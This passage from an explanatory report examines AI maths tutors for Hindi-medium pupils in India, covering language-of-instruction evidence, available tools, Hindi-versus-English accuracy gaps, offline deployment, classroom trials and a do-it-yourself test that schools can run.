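These pupils were not unusual. Tsimpli and Balasubramanian cite ASER results from the 2010s, covering about 600,000 children across India, in which nearly half of fifth-graders could not solve a second-grade subtraction problem and more than half could not fluently read a second-grade text. Those results are too old to describe Hindi-medium pupils today, but they are a reminder that many children need help with much simpler mathematics than the examination questions used to test chatbots.

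Tsimpli and Balasubramanian compare Hindi-medium and English-medium pupils in Delhi on four of the five mathematics tests, and the Hindi-medium pupils did better on all four. The researchers do not give separate averages, but their test statistics allow a rough estimate of the difference. A randomly chosen Hindi-medium pupil would outscore a randomly chosen English-medium pupil about 60% of the time in division and 57% in word problems, with ties counted as half. The figure would be 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

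The advantage was modest, and the language of teaching may not have caused it. Families choose schools for many reasons. The project also observed lessons in only two Hindi-medium and three English-medium schools in Delhi. If the tested pupils came from those five schools, one unusually good or bad school could have produced the result.

The word problems may also have favoured the Hindi-medium pupils. Most of the children could not read them, so a researcher read them aloud, in Hindi in Delhi and in Telugu in Hyderabad. This possible advantage cannot explain the results in subtraction and division, which involve very little language.

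The finding that English-medium teachers used a lot of Hindi is more reliable. Observers recorded the languages spoken in English and mathematics lessons. In Delhi's English-medium schools, they never classified a teacher's speech as English only. The teachers used Hindi by itself or mixed it with English or Urdu. Their pupils spoke mostly Hindi.

In the Hindi-medium schools, the observers classed half of the teachers' speech as Hindi and half as a mixture of Hindi and English. The observations included English lessons, so this doesn't show that mathematics teachers mixed the languages. Teachers in Hyderabad's English-medium schools used English alone more often than those in Delhi's, but they also often used Telugu or a mixture.

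English-medium pupils in Delhi may therefore want to ask a chatbot for help in Hindi, or a mix of Hindi and English. The figure of 105 million doesn't include them, but the gap between English and Hindi could affect them too.

The official figures also don't show how varied Hindi-medium pupils are. Tsimpli and Balasubramanian describe a 12-year-old boy at a Hindi-medium school who spoke Hindi with his parents and also knew English and Bhojpuri, a language of Bihar and eastern Uttar Pradesh. They also ask whether the gap between "bookish Hindi and spoken Hindi" holds children back. A child who speaks fluent Hindi at home may never have heard परिमाप, the textbook word for perimeter, outside school.

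The Hindi problems used to test chatbots come from textbooks, examination papers or translations, so they are written in standard Hindi. A chatbot's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would understand a nine-year-old who mixes Hindi with Angika, or of whether that child would understand its reply.

### The case for English-medium schooling

Many parents want English-medium schools because English gives access to university and better jobs. Tsimpli and Balasubramanian call English "the language of power" and describe pressure from parents to start teaching it in grade 3 or even grade 1. Kumar and colleagues cite studies from other countries in which parents with very little education also preferred schools that taught in a widely spoken foreign language.

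Kumar and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Tanika Chakraborty and Shilpi Kapur Bakshi of an Indian state that stopped teaching English in its government schools. The study found that the change made it harder for pupils to get into well-paid occupations later.

But that state had removed English lessons. The study is a good reason to teach English well, but it does not show that pupils should learn mathematics in English. A school can teach English as a subject and mathematics in Hindi, which is close to what the national policy recommends for the early grades.

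The lessons in Delhi suggest that English-medium schools may not provide much English. A child in such a school can have an English textbook, explanations in Hindi and a test in English. Tsimpli and Balasubramanian also cite research in which children who studied in both a second language and their home language had better learning skills than those who studied only in the second language.

The argument for Hindi is weaker for a child who speaks Santhali, because Hindi and English are both foreign to that child. Hindi is still likely to be easier to learn in Bihar, where neighbours and shopkeepers speak it or something close to it. The case for more English grows stronger as pupils approach university. A pupil who has learned all their mathematics in Hindi would at least need the English terms, many of which Hindi examination papers already print in brackets.

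## AI mathematics tutoring for Hindi-speaking pupils

By late 2026, Hindi-medium pupils could get AI help with schoolwork from Indian developers and large American companies. A search in early December 2026 found no published figure for how often any of these tools solves mathematics problems correctly in Hindi.

### Tools available in late 2026

Bodhan AI, a centre for AI in education that grew out of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, has the broadest plans. In September 2026 it released four models for Indian languages, built with AI4Bharat. As Vishnukumar (2026) explains in *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI, AI4Bharat launches four open models for Indian languages*, they turn speech into text, turn text into speech, read text from images, and translate. Each covers 22 to 27 languages. Developers can download them or use them over the internet, according to Business Standard's *Bodhan AI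 releases open-weight Indian-language AI models for education* (2026).

The four can take in a pupil's spoken or photographed question and read out the reply, but a separate model has to do the mathematics.

Bodhan AI launched its own tutor, Student TutorBot, at the same time. It is for Classes 6 to 12 and takes questions by text or voice in 22 Indian languages. It uses textbooks from NCERT and its state counterparts, guides pupils through problems step by step, and has a digital canvas for diagrams and calculations. A separate assistant for teachers drafts lesson plans and worksheets and marks pupils' work, and teachers can change or discard its output. Vishnukumar does not name the model behind the tutor or say how many people use it.

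Voice input could help the many pupils who struggle to read a word problem, but it can introduce errors. Hindi number words up to a hundred are mostly irregular, and some sound alike, such as उनसठ (*unsaṭh*, 59) and उनहत्तर (*unhattar*, 69). If the speech model confuses them, the tutor may solve the wrong problem. Tests such as GSM8K-Hi use correctly written questions, so their scores do not reflect these errors. A tutor could prevent many of them by showing the question on screen, with the numbers in digits, before solving it.

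Bihar is trying out an app called Padhai ("study") that works without the internet. Punjabi Jagran's *ਸਰਕਾਰੀ ਸਕੂਲਾਂ 'ਚ AI ਦਾ ਵੱਡਾ ਕਦਮ* (2026) reports that the pilot will run until March 2027 for Classes 3 to 5 in selected government schools in two blocks of Samastipur district. The state's partner is Pratham, a large education charity, and the app seems to be the one Pratham UK (2025) calls PadhAI. A child reads aloud, and the app checks pronunciation, speed and errors. It also includes a basic mathematics test modelled on the ASER survey. The newspaper gives no accuracy figures for either part. Padhai tests children and offers practice, so it is not a tutor they can ask about a homework problem.

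Among the large companies, Google comes closest to offering a mathematics tutor in Hindi. Its Gemini app has a Guided Learning feature that asks questions and gives hints instead of answers, and Gemini is available in several Indian languages, according to Storyboard18's *India leads global AI learning revolution as students embrace Gemini* (2026). Anthropic has a partnership with the charity Pratham to use Anthropic's model Claude across Pratham's institutions, according to Indian Link's *Pratham Aus celebrates mother organisation’s global AI milestone*. Pratham's programmes include one for girls and women who left school and are preparing for the Class 10 board examinations.

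### How many of 20 homework problems go wrong

On 20 problems like those in GSM8K-Hi, a model that scores 96.3% would give a pupil about 0.7 wrong answers (3.7% of 20), and a model that scores 61.3% would give about 7.7. The table below gives the same estimate for several models, using the Hindi and English scores from earlier sections. The last column shows the memory needed to store the model's parameters at four bits each, a common way to shrink a model for a small device.

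| Model | Wrong out of 20, Hindi | Wrong out of 20, English | Memory, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, highest setting | 0.7 | 0.7 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.7 | 0.6 | 200 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 0.3–0.9 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B, Hindi version | 10.5 | – | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.6 | – | 1 |

Some of the Hindi errors are probably scoring faults, so a teacher marking by hand might find fewer. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models of the same size are likely to do better.

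If its errors were spread at random, even the best model in the table would get a whole set of 20 right only about 47% of the time. The errors probably cluster, however. For example, a model that misunderstands the Hindi wording of ratio problems could do well for months and then fail on most of the exercises in one chapter.

### Why schools may end up with small models

An offline tutor has to fit in the device's memory. A cheap phone with 4 gigabytes can't hold both its operating system and Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves models of roughly 4 billion parameters or fewer. Compressing a model can also lower its accuracy, so the version on the phone may score lower than the one in the table.

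Many schools lack a reliable internet connection. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, the most populous Hindi-speaking state. Seven of the 102 schools considered for the study said they lacked the digital infrastructure to take part. Of the 28 that received extra help, five later dropped out because of problems such as missing devices or no internet. These schools were already partners in a computer-learning programme, so ordinary village schools may well have worse connections.

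Cost matters more to a state than to a single school. Kang and Kim reported a cost of 0.4 US cents for solving a problem with translation. At that rate, 20 questions per pupil each week would cost about 3 dollars for a class of 40 and about 1.4 million dollars for all 17.2 million pupils in Bihar's government schools. Once a model runs on a phone, further questions cost almost nothing.

Schools have alternatives to a weak model on every phone. One computer with a good graphics card could run a model the size of Gemma 3 27B for a classroom over local Wi-Fi, without internet access, though it would still need reliable electricity. Since each NCERT textbook has a fixed set of exercises, a state could have a strong model write Hindi solutions to all of them once, pay teachers to correct them, and store them in an offline app. The app couldn't respond to a pupil's own mistake, but it would avoid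 most of the errors in the table.

### Solving a problem and teaching it

A model can give a correct answer with a misleading explanation. In Hindi textbooks, similar triangles are समरूप (*samrūp*, "of the same form"). A model that translates the everyday English word "similar" might write समान (*samān*), which also means "equal". A pupil could then conclude that the sides of the two triangles have the same lengths. The model might still calculate the missing side correctly and get full marks on a test that checks only the final number.

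TutorBot's use of textbooks may help with this because the model can copy their terms. It will help less when a pupil doesn't know those terms or speaks a different kind of Hindi at home. In its training slides, *Teaching Tool Languages (MLE) Various GPTs&AI Engines*, NCERT warns teachers about accuracy in languages with little training data and tells them to keep the teacher's role central.

A good tutor also has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood and give a helpful hint. *Simulating LLM-to-LLM Tutoring for Multilingual Math Feedback* (Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) studied hints in 11 languages, including Bengali and Telugu but not Hindi. Two small language models, Mistral-7B and Aya-8B, took the place of children, and the tutor was a version of Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

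A student model first tried to solve an MGSM problem. If it failed, the tutor received the problem, the wrong solution and the correct answer, and wrote a hint without revealing that answer. The student then tried again. The researchers measured the gain as

*G* = (*A*after − *A*before) ÷ *A*before × 100,

where *A* is the student's accuracy. These are the average gains with the larger tutor in Bengali, Telugu, Thai and Swahili:

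| How the tutor produced the hint | Student instructed in the problem's language | Student instructed in English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it in English | 19.9% | 40.5% |
| Wrote it in English, then Google Translate translated it | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Wrote it in the problem's language, from English instructions | 11.5% | 28.3% |
| Wrote it in the problem's language, from instructions in that language | 17.7% | 12.3% |

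In these languages, English hints generally work better than hints in the student's own language, according to the paper's averages and its list of findings. The main exception is Mistral-7B, which gained slightly more from hints in the problem's language when its instructions were in that language too. The paper's abstract, however, says that hints help most when they are in the student's own language.

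Neither result is strong evidence about children. Mistral-7B was trained mostly on English text, so it is unsurprising that English hints suited it. A Hindi-medium pupil who reads little English would not benefit much from them.

The percentages also exaggerate small changes at low scores. A student model that goes from 5% to 7% gains 40% but solves only five more problems out of 250. This may be why Mistral-7B, with English instructions, gained 43.1% from hints written directly in the problem's language and only 7.0% from hints translated into it.

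The comparison of tutor sizes is more useful for anyone planning an offline tutor. The larger Llama generally produced bigger gains. When the tutor worked entirely in one of the four languages, the larger Llama also gave away the answer less often, in at most 2.2% of its hints, compared with up to 8.3% for the smaller one. With the other three methods it gave away the answer slightly more often than the smaller one, but never in more than 1.9% of its hints. (The software only looked for the number, so it may have counted some harmless matches.)

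### What trials in schools have found

Computer practice improved mathematics scores in India before today's chatbots existed. In a trial published in 2019, Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian tested Mindspark, a program for mathematics and Hindi that adjusts to each pupil's level, in after-school centres in Delhi. Oreopoulos and colleagues give the gain in mathematics as 0.36 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. The comparison pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional time.

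A later version replaced part of the normal lessons in government schools, which made it a fairer test. The gain after 18 months was 0.22 standard deviations.

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a trial of Khan Academy, a website with free exercises and videos, in 83 schools. All the schools could use the site, but 28 selected at random also received a member of staff whose only job was to make sure that pupils used it. These supervisors ran two sessions a week, helped pupils with the tablets and dealt with connection problems. Pupils in their schools averaged 47 minutes a week on the site, compared with 7 minutes in the other schools. After 31 weeks, they scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on a mathematics test in Hindi.

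A state should probably expect a smaller gain. The figure leaves out six schools where the researchers suspected cheating on the first test. Four of them had been assigned supervisors but dropped out of the programme early. With these schools included, the gain was 0.33. More than 40% of pupils in both groups also missed the final test, and one of the three researchers works for Khan Academy. Still, even a gain of 0.33 is large, and it came from getting pupils to use software their schools already had.

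Trials of AI chatbots have had mixed results:

| Programme | Includes an AI chatbot? | Gain, standard deviations | A middling pupil would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindspark, after school in Delhi | No | 0.36 | 64th percentile |
| Mindspark, in government schools | No | 0.22 | 59th percentile |
| Khan Academy with supervisors, Uttar Pradesh | No | 0.33–0.44 | 63rd–67th percentile |
| Gemini Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | Yes | 0.26 | 60th percentile |
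| Khan Academy with the AI tutor Khanmigo, Tennessee | Yes | 0.06–0.08 | 52nd–53rd percentile |

The trials differed in length and in what they compared the software with, so the table can't be used to rank the products. The Sierra Leone result comes from Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial in 48 classrooms where teachers used Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks.

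In the Tennessee trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the gains from using the Khanmigo chatbot were about the same as those from Khan Academy without AI. The typical pupil sent Khanmigo a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A Hindi-medium pupil may write even less to a tutor that misunderstands the question.

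In India, Google and the research group Fab AI ran a trial of Guided Learning at City Montessori School, a private school network in Lucknow. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics* (Valdes Aspillaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan, which covered about 100 classrooms in Grades 8 and 9 and about 4,150 pupils, enough to detect a gain of about 0.21 standard deviations. The registration, last updated in January 2026, gives no results and does not say whether pupils worked in English or Hindi. Storyboard18 reports that pupils were actively deepening their understanding in nearly 75% of the interactions, but this does not show whether they learned more than pupils without the tool.

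The trial also did not let pupils under 13 use Gemini because of the app's age limit. That limit would rule out most pupils in Classes 6 and 7, whom TutorBot is meant to serve.

*Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (Bhardwaj and Bhutoria, 2026) reports a trial in Rajasthan, another Hindi-speaking state, under conditions closer to those in most Hindi-medium schools. Teachers in government schools used a custom version of GPT on classroom smartboards to revise mathematics and science with Classes 7 and 9. The tool produced explanations and practice questions at three levels of difficulty. Pupils did not use it directly, so a teacher could catch an error before it reached them.

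That trial has no published results yet either, and any results will need careful reading. Seven of the 22 schools due to use the tool withdrew before the start because their teachers had to help revise the electoral roll, while no comparison school withdrew. The researchers consider the withdrawals unrelated to how well the schools were doing, but losing a third of one group can still make the two groups less alike. The researchers also registered the trial after collecting the data.

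Two Hindustan Times reports raise the concern that AI may improve pupils' homework while they learn less. According to *Does AI stop children from learning?* (2026), pupils who used AI for six months raised their homework scores by 18% and cut the time per assignment from 64 minutes to 45, but scored 20% below classmates who had not used it in examinations. *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) describes results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, covering 760,000 students. Pupils who had a chatbot write their essays scored lower, unless their lessons had taught them to check its work.

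A search in early December 2026 did not find the original studies behind either report, so it is unclear how far they show that AI caused the lower scores. The scores may instead be lower because weaker pupils ask chatbots to do their work more often. If copying is the problem, improving a chatbot's Hindi won't solve it, and more accurate answers may make copying more tempting.

### Is a flawed Hindi tutor better than none?

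Many Hindi-medium pupils have nobody at home who can help with mathematics. For them, a tutor that gets 12 of 20 problems right may be better or worse than no tutor, depending largely on whether they can spot the eight wrong answers. If the textbook prints the answers at the back, a pupil can usually see that something is wrong and ignore the explanation. Without an answer key or a teacher to ask, the pupil may learn the tutor's wrong methods along with the right ones.

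Tutoring also needs to match the pupil's level. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite tests in which Indian eighth-graders were, on average, four grades behind. A tutor that sticks to the Class 8 textbook may explain an equation correctly to a pupil who first needs help with fractions. Mindspark and the supervised Khan Academy sessions both let pupils work on material from earlier grades, which may have mattered more than anything a chatbot could add.

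Giving every pupil the same AI tutor could also be unfair. If a state chose Llama-3.1-8B, pupils asking in English would get about 3 wrong answers in 20, and those asking in Hindi nearly 8. Both groups might learn more than they would without a tutor, but the Hindi-medium pupils could still fall further behind. With GPT-OSS-120B at its highest setting, the difference in accuracy on these problems would almost disappear.

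The argument that a flawed tutor is better than none justifies using a small offline model only where nothing better can reach the pupil. In a school with a usable internet connection, a strong online model is the fairer choice. Without one, solutions that a teacher has already checked are safer than a small model answering by itself. In either case, the trial in Uttar Pradesh suggests that some of the money should pay for an adult to be in the room with the pupils.

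### A test a school could run

A school can compare how well an AI tutor does mathematics in English and Hindi in about a day, using the textbooks it already has. Teachers would choose 30 problems from the chapters the class will study, including plenty of word problems, and find each one in both the English and Hindi editions of the NCERT book. They would check that the numbers match, then change them identically in both languages for about ten of the problems, because the model may have seen the originals in training.

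A tester then gives the tutor each problem three times in each language, starting a new conversation every time, which produces 180 responses. The tester should use the same version of the tool and the same kind of phone as pupils will, and should photograph the page or speak if pupils will do so.

Teachers mark the responses by hand. For the rectangular field from the first section, 200 metres wide and twice as long, they could check the following:

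| What to check | What counts as right |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 1,200 metres in any form, including १२०० or 1.2 kilometres |
| Reading of the question | The length is twice the width |
| Steps | Each follows from the last, and the sum of length and width is doubled |
| Terms | The words in the class textbook, such as परिमाप for perimeter |
| Clarity | A pupil in the class can read the explanation and then solve a similar problem alone |

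Only the last check measures whether pupils have learned anything. It needs a few pupils and takes longer than the others, so a school might do it for only five or six problems.

Single-response accuracy is the first figure for teachers to check, since a pupil normally reads only one response. A tutor as accurate as the 61.3% model would get about 35 of the 90 Hindi responses wrong, and one as accurate as the 96.3% model would get only three or four wrong. Thirty problems are enough to tell those two models apart but too few to prove that a tutor is reliable, because a tutor that solves all 30 could still be wrong on nearly one problem in ten.

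To compare the languages, the teachers can count a problem as solved if the tutor gets it right in at least two of the three tries, and then list the problems it solves in only one language. If it solves eight only in English and one only in Hindi, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.04). A split of six to two could easily be luck, and the school would need to test more problems to find out.

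The tester can also tell the tutor in Hindi, "I got 600 metres. Where did I go wrong?" Either a misreading or a missing step can lead to 600, so a tutor that immediately explains one of these mistakes is guessing. A better tutor asks to see the pupil's working.

The school should keep the problems and the marked responses, and run the test again whenever the provider changes the model.
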